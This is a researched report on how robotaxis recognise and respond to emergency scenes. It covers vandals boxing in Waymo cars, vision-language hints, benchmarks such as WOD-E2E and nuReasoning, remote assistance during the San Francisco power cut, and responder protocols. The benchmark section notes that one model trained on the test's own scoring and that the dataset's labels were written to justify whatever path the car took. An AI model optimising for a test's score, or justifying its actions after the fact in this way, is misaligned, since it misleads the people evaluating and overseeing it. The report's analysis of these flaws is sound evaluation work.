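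People can also use objects to stop driverless cars. In Denver, where Waymo began its service in September 2026, a man has been stopping his Toyota Corolla in front of robotaxis, boxing them in with traffic cones and throwing eggs at them. Police1's *Man has trapped Waymos in cones and egged them 30+ times* (2026) and Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* both report about 30 or more incidents. His motive is unknown, but Tangermann's *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (2026) reports that his car is registered to a company that supplies vehicles to drivers for Lyft, a rival ride service.

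The man has no authority to close a street, but his cones look just like those of someone who does. A car that ignored them would be harder to trap but more likely to drive into a construction zone, as Waymo's cars had done that spring. Signs or text in view can also mislead models that interpret scenes.

Eggs thrown at a robotaxi do little harm, but people who stop one can put its passenger in danger. Suppose two men stand in front of a robotaxi at night and demand that the woman inside open the door. They couldn't be sure whether a human driver would reverse, steer round them, or sound the horn and creep forward, but they can be fairly sure that a robotaxi will wait. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, reports a case in which vandals attacked a Waymo car and left its passenger helpless and "in grave danger".

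In the earlier calculation, the loss from stopping for the wrong person was only 1, because the car wasted just a few seconds. If staying put leaves a passenger with attackers, the loss may be closer to 60. With *A* still at 20, the car should then stay only if it is at least 75% sure that the people outside have a good reason to hold it (60 ÷ 80). It must still stop to avoid hitting them, but it should then look for a safe way out, such as an empty road behind it.

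Legitimate and hostile obstruction can look alike. Software trained to escape from vandals might well have driven on when the San Francisco firefighter smashed a Cruise car's window to protect the hoses. A crowd hammering on a car may be trying to signal that somebody is trapped underneath. Several of the cars in San Francisco and Austin caused trouble by stopping correctly and then setting off again, so a car would need very strong evidence that people are hostile before driving away from them. A passenger could supply some of that evidence by pressing a help button, since passengers usually know whether the people outside are firefighters.

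Crowds have also burned empty Waymo robotaxis, including one in San Francisco's Chinatown in February 2024 and several during protests in downtown Los Angeles in June 2025. Better gesture recognition is unlikely to save a car once a crowd surrounds it. Keeping cars away is more useful, and Waymo suspended service in the affected part of Los Angeles during the protests. Operators can do this only for dangers they know about, such as a planned demonstration, and not for an encounter with two men on a street corner.

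Waymo otherwise relies largely on the police and the courts, which act after an incident. Los Angeles police arrested a man in July 2026 over an attack on a Waymo car in East Hollywood, which a bystander had filmed, according to *LAPD Arrests Alleged Vandal of Hollywood Waymo* (2026). In Denver, the district attorney's office initially said it didn't believe the egg thrower had committed a crime, because he had caused no damage. According to Tangermann, Waymo put its costs at about $2,000, and prosecutors have been collecting evidence of damage and looking for a legal way to make the egg thrower stop.

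## How do machines detect such scenes, and how well do they do in tests?

Driverless cars recognize emergency scenes mostly by detecting individual elements, such as sirens, flashing lights, cones and people in uniform. Working out what these elements mean together is harder, and developers have begun to add vision-language models to do this alongside the faster software that drives the car. Public tests don't yet show how well this works at an arrest or a fire, because they consist mainly of roadworks, odd objects and awkward traffic. A car could do well on several of these tests and still drive into an area the police have closed.

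### Lights and sirens

To detect a siren, a car needs microphones and software that can distinguish the rising and falling tone from engine noise, music and horns. It can estimate the siren's direction because the sound reaches each microphone at a slightly different time. With two microphones 1.5 metres apart, sound from a siren directly to one side reaches the nearer one about 4 milliseconds earlier. Tall buildings make this estimate unreliable because the loudest sound may be an echo from the wrong street. A car that detects a siren must still predict what the emergency vehicle will do, which Cruise said was the difficulty when its car collided with a fire truck.

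Cameras detect flashing lights, and the software usually has to compare several frames because a lit beacon in a single frame can look like a brake light, a shop sign or a reflection. Low sun can wash out the lights' colour, and at night their glare can hide the vehicle carrying them.

Even with perfect detection, the car has to decide what to do, because the same flashing lights can mean that it should pull over, stay back, turn round or pass slowly, depending on what the crew or officers are doing.

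### Objects, maps and reports from other cars

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes three kinds of sensor. Lidar measures shapes and distances with laser pulses, cameras read signs and colours, and radar tracks speed and works in rain and fog. Software then sorts what they detect into classes such as car, cone or pedestrian.

This stage can fail because a class is missing or too broad. An unmarked police car, for example, looks like any other car until its hidden lights come on. Police tape is also difficult because it can be too narrow for lidar to detect at a distance. Beams 0.2 degrees apart are about 17 centimetres apart at 50 metres, so they can miss tape 7.5 centimetres wide. The gap shrinks to the width of the tape only at about 21 metres, barely more than a car needs to stop from 35 mph. A camera can pick up the tape from further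 away in daylight, but the software still has to recognise it.

Maps can help before the car arrives. Waymo treats its detailed maps as a "prior", meaning information the car has before its sensors observe the scene, and updates them continuously. For example, if a detector raises an alert at 99% of closed streets and 1% of open ones, and one street in 10,000 is closed, only about 1% of its alerts are right. A car that stopped for every alert would keep stopping needlessly. But if a road agency or another car has already reported a possible closure, and the chance of a closure is therefore 50% before the detector is used, the same alert is right 99% of the time.

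Reports from other cars can also mislead. If a robotaxi drives between the cones without recognising a closure, its report may show the lane in normal use. It isn't public whether this played any part when seven Waymo cars entered closed lanes on the same day in May 2026.

### From parts to a meaning

Three patrol cars stand at angles across a street with their doors open, and a man is lying on the road. Most adults would recognise an armed arrest almost at once. Good perception software could correctly list the cars, doors and people, but the same list would also fit a crash in which a car had hit the man.

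A crash scene and an armed arrest differ mostly in how people position themselves. After a crash, helpers crouch beside the injured person. During an armed arrest, officers take cover behind their cars, facing the suspect from a distance, and keep the space between them empty because they may have to shoot across it. A planner that searches for free space could route the car through that gap. At a crash, an officer may wave traffic past slowly, but at an armed arrest the car should stop well short or leave.

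Engineers could write a rule for this arrangement of people and cars, but they would then need another for a hostage scene, another for a suspected bomb, and so on. A planner trained on driving logs might learn some of these without rules, but the logs would contain very few armed arrests. Vision-language models are attractive here because they are trained on huge amounts of text and images unrelated to driving, presumably including many arrests.

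### Waymo's slower model

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes two components. A sensor encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data over time and quickly produces a list of objects and their properties. A vision-language model, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini and then adapted to driving, interprets the camera images. Both feed a "world decoder" that forecasts what other road users will do and generates the car's path. In a 2026 presentation, Waymo also lists text prompts as inputs to the system and written rationales as outputs.

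The 2025 post gives the example of a vehicle on fire with a clear lane beside it. The vision-language model can add a signal that prompts the car to turn round or take another route. The fire is a physical hazard, but a map of free space would miss it. The 2026 post gives a social example, a police officer using hand signals at a collision. It calls the model's contributions "hints" because such models are too slow for real-time control and have too little spatial awareness on their own. The model can influence the path but doesn't steer the car. Neither post says how often the model runs, how long it takes or how much a hint affects the path.

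The effect of a hint depends heavily on how the planner weighs it against the penalty for staying put. In the simplified planner used earlier for construction zones, a car enters a coned-off lane when the chance of a closure times 100 is less than that penalty. If a correct hint raises the chance from 5% to 30%, the car stays put when the penalty is 20 but still enters the lane when the penalty is 40.

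False hints are also dangerous. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that "even the best AI models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate". He was criticising rivals that rely on a single AI system from sensors to steering, but a hint can also be a hallucination. A model that wrongly reported a police cordon could make the car start a U-turn in a busy street. The car that blocked the ambulance in Austin was halfway through a U-turn.

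Waymo has a separate system that checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. This check should catch a path that would hit a fire engine, but it can reject a path through a closed scene only if some part of the software has recognised that the scene is closed.

According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo was describing the technology in its commercial cars, whereas an earlier model, EMMA, was a research prototype. If so, the Waymo cars that entered closed freeway lanes in 2026 were using a vision-language model, or software that had learned from one. The model may have missed the closures, its output may have reached the planner too late, or the planner may have given other information more weight.

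Waymo's largest models are too big to run in the car, so it trains smaller "student" models to copy them, and some of their knowledge may also be lost in the process. A student that copies its teacher well on average can still copy it badly in scenes that almost never occur, such as armed arrests. Waymo uses another model, the Critic, to review recorded drives for mistakes, which it says keeps the driving software from evaluating itself. But Waymo builds both from the same underlying model, so they may share some blind spots.

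### How long does it take to reason in words?

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025), from the chip company NVIDIA, describes a vision-language-action model, which takes in images and produces text and a path for the car. Its inputs are images from two front cameras and data on the car's recent motion. The model first writes a short explanation, such as that the car is moving right to avoid construction barriers. It then generates a path for about the next six seconds, based partly on that explanation.

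The whole process took 99 milliseconds on a powerful graphics processor, compared with 29 without the explanation. The extra 70 milliseconds were spent writing about 40 tokens (words or pieces of words). A car at 35 mph travels 1.1 metres in those 70 milliseconds, which hardly matters. The model writes an explanation for every input, even when nothing unusual is happening.

Longer reasoning delays a driving model's response. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *nuReasoning*, compared two versions of a model. One generated a path directly in 202 milliseconds, while the other wrote out its reasoning first and took 1,712. A car at 35 mph travels nearly 24 metres in the extra second and a half, and the quality of the paths did not improve. But training on written reasoning raised the planning score from 65 to 73 out of 100, even when the model wrote nothing while driving.

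Reasoning in words may therefore be more useful for training a car's software than for driving. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* recommends the company's newer and much larger model, Alpamayo 2 Super, partly as an "offline teacher" for models small enough to run in a car.

Still, a delay of 1.5 seconds matters less with many social hazards than when a child runs into the road. The car in Los Angeles was at the arrest scene for 15 seconds, and a school bus stop may last longer. A car that slows to 15 mph at the first sign of trouble covers only 10 metres while a slower model processes the scene.

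How far back the model's input goes may matter more. In a sample configuration for Alpamayo 2 Super, NVIDIA gives the model four frames from each camera, apparently a tenth of a second apart, so they span 0.3 seconds. A light that flashes once a second, on for half a second and off for half a second, would look the same in all four frames about 40% of the time. Later frames would show the change, but a system could use them only if it also retained the earlier ones.

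### Waymo's test of rare situations

Waymo's researchers built *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a well-known public test of driving in rare situations. It contains 4,021 clips of 20 seconds each, in 11 categories. When the researchers tried their selection method on 6.4 million miles of recorded driving, an automatic search kept 0.1% and human reviewers reduced that to 0.03%. The model being tested receives images from eight cameras, the car's recent motion and a rough direction (left, right or straight on), and has to produce a path for the next five seconds.

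The test contains social hazards. Its search criteria include emergency vehicles that block the road or that the car has to pull over for, road closures, and people in uniform directing traffic, but they don't mention arrests or school buses. Most of the other criteria concern physical hazards or ordinary traffic, and intersections, debris and pedestrians make up the largest share of the clips. The examples on Waymo's *End-to-End Driving* page include a flock of birds, a deer at night, a fallen scooter and a car driving the wrong way at 70 mph.

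Expert raters scored three possible paths for each scene from 0 to 10. A model's path gets the full rating of a path that it stays close to. Further away, the score falls steeply:

score = rating × 0.1^(*d* − 1)

Here *d* is the model's distance from the rated path divided by the permitted distance, and the formula applies when *d* is more than 1. The lowest possible score is 4.

If a car is stopped in front of a fire hose, the best path is to stay put, which is rated 10. The permitted distance forwards for a stationary car is 2 metres after three seconds and 3.6 metres after five. A model that moved the car forward 3.5 metres in five seconds could therefore also get 10, although the car might by then be on top of the hose. If the car moved twice the permitted distance, the formula would give 1, which the rules raise to 4.

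The raters' rules are also lenient about the law. Each path starts with 10 points and loses 2 for a safety fault, a legal fault or a late reaction. A path whose only fault was illegally passing a stopped school bus would keep 8 points, above the 6 that Xu and colleagues regard as the minimum for a safe and feasible path.

The best model they describe, Poutine, scored 7.986. It builds on a vision-language model and reasons in words before choosing a path. But two other models that do the same scored 7.736 and 7.556, and a model with no language component scored 7.779. Poutine's developers also used the test's scoring method as the reward in training, which probably explains part of its lead. These results are from 2025. According to Waymo's *Challenges* page, the company held no formal competition in 2026 but kept the leaderboard open.

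Waymo ranks models by their average score over 11 categories. A model that scored 4 instead of 8 on every scene in the special-vehicles category would lose only 0.36 points overall (4 ÷ 11). That is less than the 0.44-point gap between Poutine and the weakest model that Xu and colleagues describe in detail. A model can therefore rank high even if it fails completely around fire engines, and people may miss the failure unless they check that category separately.

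### A larger test, with labels from hindsight

The nuReasoning dataset is newer and larger, with 20,000 clips from cars run by Motional, a driverless car company. Its categories include work zones, emergency vehicles and roadside incidents, and unusual traffic controls, including people directing traffic by hand. Work zones make up a large share of the clips, which is useful because Waymo has had trouble with them. When Huang and colleagues limited work zones to a fifth of the training clips, the planning score fell from 73 to 68, though this also left less training data overall.

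They also asked models more than 16,000 questions about the scenes. These are the scores on multiple-choice questions.

| Model | Where things are | How things move | What the car should do | How risky another action would be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 73% | 55% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56% | 72% | 53% | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 48% | 75% | 45% | 47% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained on the dataset | 93% | 93% | 74% | 83% |

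The general models were best at identifying where things are or how they move, and worse at deciding what to do. They were also poor at giving precise positions. Gemini 3.1 Pro's coordinates were close enough only 2.4% of the time, which fits Waymo's remark about weak spatial awareness. Training on the dataset helped a great deal, though some of the gain probably came from learning how its labels are worded.

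Those labels could justify a dangerous response to a social hazard, because Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted the explanations with access to the path that the car later took. Its instructions were to treat that path as the truth and, if a traffic control seemed to contradict it, to interpret the scene so that the path made sense. Applied to the robotaxi in Los Angeles, this method would produce a reason why turning left past the suspect was correct. Human reviewers then corrected mistakes in the labels, but they also compared the labels with what the car had done.

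The selection of clips has a similar effect. A scene qualifies only if something unusual clearly changed the car's behaviour, for example by making it brake or wait. A clip of a car driving through police tape at a steady speed would get a low difficulty score and probably be left out. The dataset is therefore especially likely to miss the worst failures to notice a social hazard.

### Familiar objects with an unusual meaning

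Some researchers have tried to directly detect semantic anomalies, in which the objects are familiar and only their meaning is unusual. An example is a truck carrying a load of traffic lights on the freeway. A good detector will correctly label them as traffic lights, but they don't control anybody. In Searle's terms, they lack the context that would give them their status.

In an early attempt, *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (2023), Elhafsi and colleagues gave a language model a description of the objects in a scene and had it reason step by step about which might confuse the robot. In tests on a simulated driving system and a robot that handled objects, the model's judgements generally agreed with human reasoning.

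*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) added a faster first stage, which turns a description of the scene into a list of numbers and uses them to judge whether the scene is abnormal. Its driving experiments covered only two classes of anomaly, and the system needed correct scene descriptions to make up for the object detector's mistakes. A version that worked partly from images raised false alarms about things that looked new but had no special meaning. A small language model also did worse as the number of objects grew, so it may also do badly with arrests and fires, which usually involve many people and vehicles. These results are dated because language models and object detectors have improved greatly, but an error in the first stage can still mislead a better model in the second.

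### Social norms and household robots

*EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can identify the right way to behave around people. It has 1,853 questions about short first-person videos. In one video, a hiking partner is stuck in the mud. Helping is cooperative, but stepping into the same mud is unsafe. The model has to choose among five actions and then pick the best reason for its choice.

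The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose both the right action and the right reason 54% of the time, against 92% for humans. Giving the same answer every time would have scored 25%. In a sample of 100 questions, over 70% of the models' errors came from misjudging norms and less than 25% from misperceiving the scene. This suggests that recognising the parts of a scene is easier than judging which norms apply. But the models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do much better.

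Unlike the driving sets, this test is almost entirely social. Its seven kinds of norm include politeness, privacy, personal space and cooperation, but none is about authority, such as who may close a street or give an order, so a model could learn to stand at a polite distance from strangers without learning that police tape applies to it.

Whether a household robot should unlock the front door depends on who is outside and who is asking. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced ASIMOV, a test of such judgements. Each question describes a situation, sometimes with a picture, and gives an instruction. The model has to judge whether carrying out the instruction would be desirable. The researchers compare its answers with those of humans, both when the model is given a "constitution", a set of written rules for the robot, and when it is not.

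They give Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics as an example of such rules. Under the Second Law, a robot must obey human orders unless obeying would lead to someone getting hurt. The law doesn't distinguish between a police officer, the owner of the house and a burglar, so a robot following it might well unlock the door for any of them. A useful constitution for social hazards would have to specify who may give which orders.

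### From a right answer to safe driving

A model that answers questions well has shown that it can interpret a scene when someone points it out, but a driverless car has to notice for itself that the situation has changed. In nuReasoning, human experts chose the moment at which the car had to decide, and in ASIMOV the model can tell from the question that an instruction may be a bad idea.

A machine must also act on what it recognises. A model rewarded only for good explanations could correctly write that it should stop for an officer and then drive on. In one experiment, NVIDIA's researchers trained the driving model Alpamayo-R1 this way. The average grade for its explanations rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but its paths matched those explanations less often and strayed slightly further from the paths human drivers had taken. Adding a reward for consistency between explanations and paths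 fixed most of this.

NVIDIA's *Physical AI AV Reasoning Challenge* (2026) lists emergency scenes among its subjects, but its main track scores only written explanations. The track has 260 events, and an AI model grades how closely each explanation matches a hidden answer. On NVIDIA's reasoning benchmark, OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.5 scored 0.502 and Alpamayo 2 Super scored 0.433. Only Alpamayo 2 Super is built to produce paths for a car, so GPT-5.5's higher score is little evidence that it would drive better.

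Tests can also be too short to catch a failure. Several driverless cars in San Francisco stopped correctly at a fire and then drove on after a pause. They would have done well in a five-second test that began as they arrived. The car on East Oltorf Street also did well at first, stopping for the school bus before any other vehicle did.

Simulators can run for longer and let the car's actions affect what happens next. In NVIDIA's simulator, Alpamayo-R1 left the drivable area in 11% of 75 difficult scenes, compared with 17% for a version that didn't reason in words. It came dangerously close to another road user in 3% of the scenes, compared with 4% for the other version. NVIDIA calls this a 25% reduction, but the difference is about one scene and well within the margin of error.

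The simulator counted only those two kinds of failure, so a car that drove through police tape into an empty street would have recorded none. To avoid errors caused by poor graphics, the researchers also ignored any event in which the car was more than 4 metres from the real car's path. If the real car had turned round at the tape and the simulated car had gone straight on, the two paths would soon have been more than 4 metres apart, and even a near miss with an officer beyond the tape would not have counted.

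## What do remote staff add?

Remote staff can interpret a scene that a car's software is unsure about, and they can talk to police and passengers. Remote help works best when one car has stopped somewhere safe and needs a simple fact confirmed. It works badly when the car needs an answer at once, when the software sends the wrong question, or when hundreds of cars need help together, as happened in San Francisco during a power cut in December 2025.

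### How a request works

Most public information about remote assistance comes from an investigation by US Senator Edward Markey, who sent 14 questions to seven companies in February 2026. The companies described much the same process in their replies.

A car requests help from remote staff when its software meets something ambiguous. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, gives the example of an unusual road closure. At Waymo, nobody watches a car before it asks for help, according to the company's letter to Markey. Each request goes to an available agent who has passed a test for that type of question. The agent gets live and recorded camera views and a 3D map of what the sensors detect, according to techyes' *Waymo san francisco power outage*. At Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, staff can also hear what the car's microphones pick up and see what it plans to do next.

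Some requests are factual questions, such as whether a vehicle is a school bus with its signals on. Others are for approval of a plan. A Motional car, for example, will stop and propose a plan, and the agent can approve it or suggest another, such as two lane changes to get around a blocked pick-up area. Waymo's agents can also suggest a path around an obstacle. They answer within "a matter of seconds" on average, then move on to another car.

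A remote driver, by contrast, steers and brakes the car, and so needs a nearly live view of the road. At 35 mph, a car travels nearly 4 metres in a quarter-second delay. Six of the seven companies told Markey that their staff don't drive the cars. Tesla allows remote driving as a last resort, at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool for prompting a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 it had used the tool only in training.

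The companies also said that their cars can reject bad advice. For example, a Waymo car will wait if a cyclist is about to ride into a path that an agent has suggested. This protects people from physical hazards better than from social ones, because a collision check would not stop a car from passing a stopped school bus on a clear road. A car that requests help because its software can't tell whether the bus's signals are on is also unlikely to detect a wrong answer.

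### What the companies told Markey

The table combines the companies' letters with later answers in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). The delay is the time data takes to travel one way, and doesn't include the time a person needs to look and decide.

| Company | Where remote staff work | What they may do | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Coppell, Texas, and Pittsburgh | Give information or advice | Not disclosed |
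| May Mobility | Ann Arbor, Michigan | Suggest or approve driving choices | 100–140 milliseconds, 500 at worst |
| Motional | Las Vegas | Approve a plan or suggest another | 300 from the car, 80 back to it |
| Nuro | United States | Give limited, structured input | 200 |
| Tesla | Austin and Palo Alto, California | Advise, change the path, drive at up to 10 mph | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | Answer questions or suggest paths | 150 from US centres, 250 from abroad |
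| Zoox | United States | Assess the scene or suggest a path | 333 at worst |

All seven companies refused to disclose how often remote staff help their cars, so outsiders can't tell how much the cars depend on that help. Motional did say that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by March 2026, but it didn't explain what makes up the rest.

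Only Waymo gave a staff number. It has about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. About half of the agents are in the Philippines. The Event Response Team, which deals with collisions and talks to police, is entirely in the United States.

Training and working hours for remote staff vary by company. Motional trains its staff for about 60 days. Waymo tests applicants for colour blindness and spatial recognition, and recertifies its agents every six months. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's staff work less than eight hours and take a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked.

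Markey's report criticises Waymo for relying on overseas staff, who need a Philippine driving licence but not an American one. Transmitting overseas adds a tenth of a second, which hardly matters if a person then takes several seconds to answer. The lack of an American licence is a better objection, because an agent may need to know American traffic rules, such as those about school buses. Waymo says it trains these agents in local road rules.

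Neither a slow connection nor the lack of a US licence seems likely to explain the remote agent's wrong answer about the Austin school bus on January 12. The NTSB places the agent in Michigan, and both the car and the bus were stationary.

### Can a yes-or-no answer carry a social judgement?

A yes-or-no answer is enough when the software has already identified the fact that matters. The question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" met that condition, because a correct "Yes" should have kept the car where it was.

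An arrest is harder to reduce to one question. If the robotaxi in Los Angeles had sent an agent the question "Is the street on the left open?", the agent could truthfully have answered "Yes", and the car would still have driven past the suspect. A broader question, such as "Should the car be here at all?", would have been more useful. But software that has failed to recognize what is happening in a scene is unlikely to send the right question about it.

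One solution is to let agents tell the car, unprompted, what its software has missed. Motional comes close to this, since its agents may direct a car at an emergency scene to move or to stop safely while they assess the situation. But the car must first send a request, and it may never do so if its software detects only an open street.

Agents can also get a simple question wrong because they join the scene partway through and usually stay for only a few seconds. Waymo measures their performance by correctness and handling time. Measuring handling time makes sense when a car is blocking traffic, but it could encourage agents to answer before looking properly.

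Software could allow for such mistakes by treating an answer as evidence. Suppose it is 90% confident that a bus has its signals on, and agents answer this kind of question correctly 95% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are on is still about 32%:

0.9 × 0.05 ÷ (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 0.32

If the cut-off for waiting is 50%, the car will drive on. A second "No" from another agent would reduce the chance to about 2% if the two agents' errors are independent. These figures are invented, and two people looking at the same glare might well make the same mistake. Still, asking for a second opinion would do little harm at a school bus, where the car can safely wait.

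### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote agent before going. The company introduced these checks during its early deployment "out of an abundance of caution", according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its software resolves most requests before an agent answers, but these checks could hold a car at the junction until an agent responded.

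The first traffic lights failed at around noon. In a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) says its cars had no notable trouble with the dark lights for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests to remote staff rose far above their usual level, and answers slowed down. Cars waiting at junctions then added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 p.m.

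Waits can grow long even when requests only slightly exceed what agents can handle. If 70 agents spend 30 seconds on each request, they can answer 140 a minute. If 150 a minute arrive, the backlog grows by 10 a minute, and after 55 minutes 550 cars are waiting. The newest request then takes about four minutes to reach an agent. The number of agents is a real figure from two months later and the other figures are hypothetical, but the example shows how a service that normally answers in seconds can fail quite suddenly. A power cut can cause such an excess of requests because it gives all the cars the same difficulty at once, whereas they normally run into difficulties at different times.

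Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars in the affected area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, an average of nearly two per car. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA (2026), the county transportation authority, both report these stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars. The car drove on after more than 96% of the stops, and ordinary congestion caused some of them. Waymo's cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day.

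The city recorded 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday, according to SFMTA. Besides the 40-minute ambulance delay, a stopped car blocked a fire crew on its way to an active fire near Grant Avenue. In seven incidents, driverless cars blocked public transport vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes. Firefighters also had to move a Waymo car at the burning substation, but the backlog can't explain that case because they arrived at about 2:20 p.m., well before the surge.

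Waymo's hotline for first responders was overloaded too. Emergency dispatchers called it 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold, with one dispatcher staying on for 53 minutes. Mass Transit's *CA* (2026), a reprinted San Francisco Chronicle article, reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's co-chief executive about the car on Grant Avenue at 5:46 p.m. Reports of stuck cars peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended rides, probably because the cars still had to drive back through the same dark junctions.

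There had been a warning six months earlier, on June 8, 2025. Dispatchers called the hotline five times, for 38 minutes in all, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the December stoppage looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure. That seems mostly right, although the rule that made cars wait for confirmation was part of their software. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar writing for Stanford CIS, points out that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. A remote agent who helps one car at a time may not be able to free it until someone else moves the car in front.

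Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. The company can also mark an area as blacked out, so cars there need fewer confirmations. At a city hearing in March 2026, it described better staffing for major incidents, more training for hotline staff and a triage system, but it wouldn't say how many people it had added. Marking an area should help in the next power cut, but less so after an earthquake, when cars might face blocked streets, crowds and improvised instructions, and the right response could differ from one corner to the next.

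### How much should driverless cars rely on remote staff?

Remote staff know a great deal about the world that is hard to put into software. An agent can recognise an armed arrest from a few seconds of video and phone the police to ask which streets to avoid. The NTSB reports that after the collision with the girl in Santa Monica, a Waymo agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb. Agents can also talk to an officer through the car's loudspeaker, which partly makes up for the missing driver. Markey (2026), in a letter urging NHTSA to investigate, concedes that remote staff may be "an important redundancy mechanism".

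A remote agent in Michigan or the Philippines may know the rules of the road but not which San Francisco alley the fire engines use. Tesla tries to recruit people familiar with local driving laws, and one of its two centres is in Austin, where its robotaxi service began. Talking to remote staff also takes time. Officials from the City & County of San Francisco argue in *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023) that eye contact, simple gestures and conversation on the spot are "much faster" than the remote substitutes.

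A slow response from remote staff matters much less at a school bus than when the car is blocking an ambulance or stopped near a gunman. The software therefore has to choose a sensible place to wait before the staff answer.

Critics also doubt that human help can keep up with growing fleets. Waymo replies that its cars need less help per mile as the software improves, so staff numbers don't have to grow as fast as the fleet. That is plausible for ordinary days, but not for an event that confuses every car. If the fleet in a city doubles while requests per mile halve, the daily workload and the staff stay the same, but such an event produces twice as many requests as before.

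William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argued that the December jams could have been resolved by letting the cars proceed without the human check. He is probably right about dark traffic lights, where a car can follow the four-way-stop rule. No such rule covers an arrest, so removing the check there would leave the car with only its software's interpretation of the scene. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings of George Mason University instead called for regulation of how operators use remote assistance. A California bill, SB 1246, would require manufacturers to maintain enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous sessions, according to CalMatters, but this would help only if there were enough staff to answer.

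Remote assistance also makes it harder to say who is responsible for a mistake, since software generates the question, a person in another state or country answers it, and the software acts on the answer. The companies reply that the ADS remains in control throughout and that they keep records of remote sessions. An investigator could use those records to find out who answered what, but Waymo declined to give Markey details of any incidents in which remote assistance played a part. Waymo says it decertifies agents instantly for mistakes and retrains them before they return. These steps may correct a careless agent, but they won't fix a badly chosen question or a shortage of staff.

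## What rules govern encounters with emergency responders?

In the United States, state law governs most encounters between driverless cars and first responders, and it mainly covers what happens after a car has reached the scene. Companies have to tell police and fire crews how to identify, stop and move their cars. California has the strictest rules. Since July 1, 2026, companies there have had to answer responders' calls within 30 seconds and, when an official asks, direct their cars away from an emergency within two minutes. Texas and Arizona rely more on written plans. No federal standard yet defines how well a car must behave around a fire engine.

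### One encounter, step by step

In a first responder interaction plan, an operator tells emergency services how to recognise, stop, move and disable its vehicles, and whom to call. For example, if an empty self-driving Jaguar is blocking a San Francisco street that a fire engine needs to use, a police officer could use the plan to find out how to move the car or whom to call.

An officer first has to realise that nobody is driving the car. Waymo's *California Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2024) tells responders to look for the white paint, the roof sensor housing with its blue band, and the extra sensors on the front wings. Tesla's cars are harder to pick out, and at night, from the cab of a fire engine, they could easily be mistaken for private cars. According to Tesla's *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan*, they are Model Ys with "Robotaxi"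 in gold lettering, a more angular front and rear, and one extra camera.

Next, the officer has to reach the company. Waymo runs a free 24-hour hotline and asks callers for their name and agency, and for the car's number, licence plate and location. An officer who can get into the car can instead press one of the disengage buttons on the steering wheel, which starts a call to support staff.

Holding the car still is the easiest step, because a Waymo car will not drive itself while a door is open. If the doors are locked, the officer can ask Waymo to unlock them remotely, or break a window if there is no time. Waymo advises chocking the wheels and keeping a door open until the car is switched off. These measures work well when a car is creeping towards a fire hose, but here they would keep the Jaguar in the fire engine's way.

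To move the car, the officer has to ask Waymo's representative to authorise manual mode, and may have to prove their identity. Otherwise, anyone who got in could drive off with the car. But the process takes time, as the deputy constable at the Dallas explosion found. If responders can't reach anyone at Waymo, the guide allows them to use "appropriate means", presumably including pushing, to get the car off the road, and warns that this will probably damage its sensors.

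After a crash or a fire, responders may also need to disable the car. The start-stop button does nothing while the car is in autonomous mode. If they can't switch it to manual mode, they can cut two cables at the 12-volt battery under the bonnet, then lift the rear seat and turn a key to disconnect the high-voltage battery. A tow truck should carry the car on a flatbed, because towing it on its wheels can cause serious damage.

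The guide also covers traffic stops. The car should pull over and stay there until the stop is over, and a Waymo representative can ask the officer through the open window whether the car may leave. This should prevent a repeat of a 2022 stop in San Francisco, when a driverless car drove away as the officer was walking off.

The last step is to keep the rest of the fleet out of the area. Waymo's December 2024 guide has no instructions for this, but California has since made it a legal requirement.

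### California's deadlines

California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1777* (2024), which covers these encounters, became law after complaints from San Francisco's public safety officials. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then adopted detailed rules on April 28, 2026. The main deadlines in the rules are listed below.

| What the company must do | Deadline |
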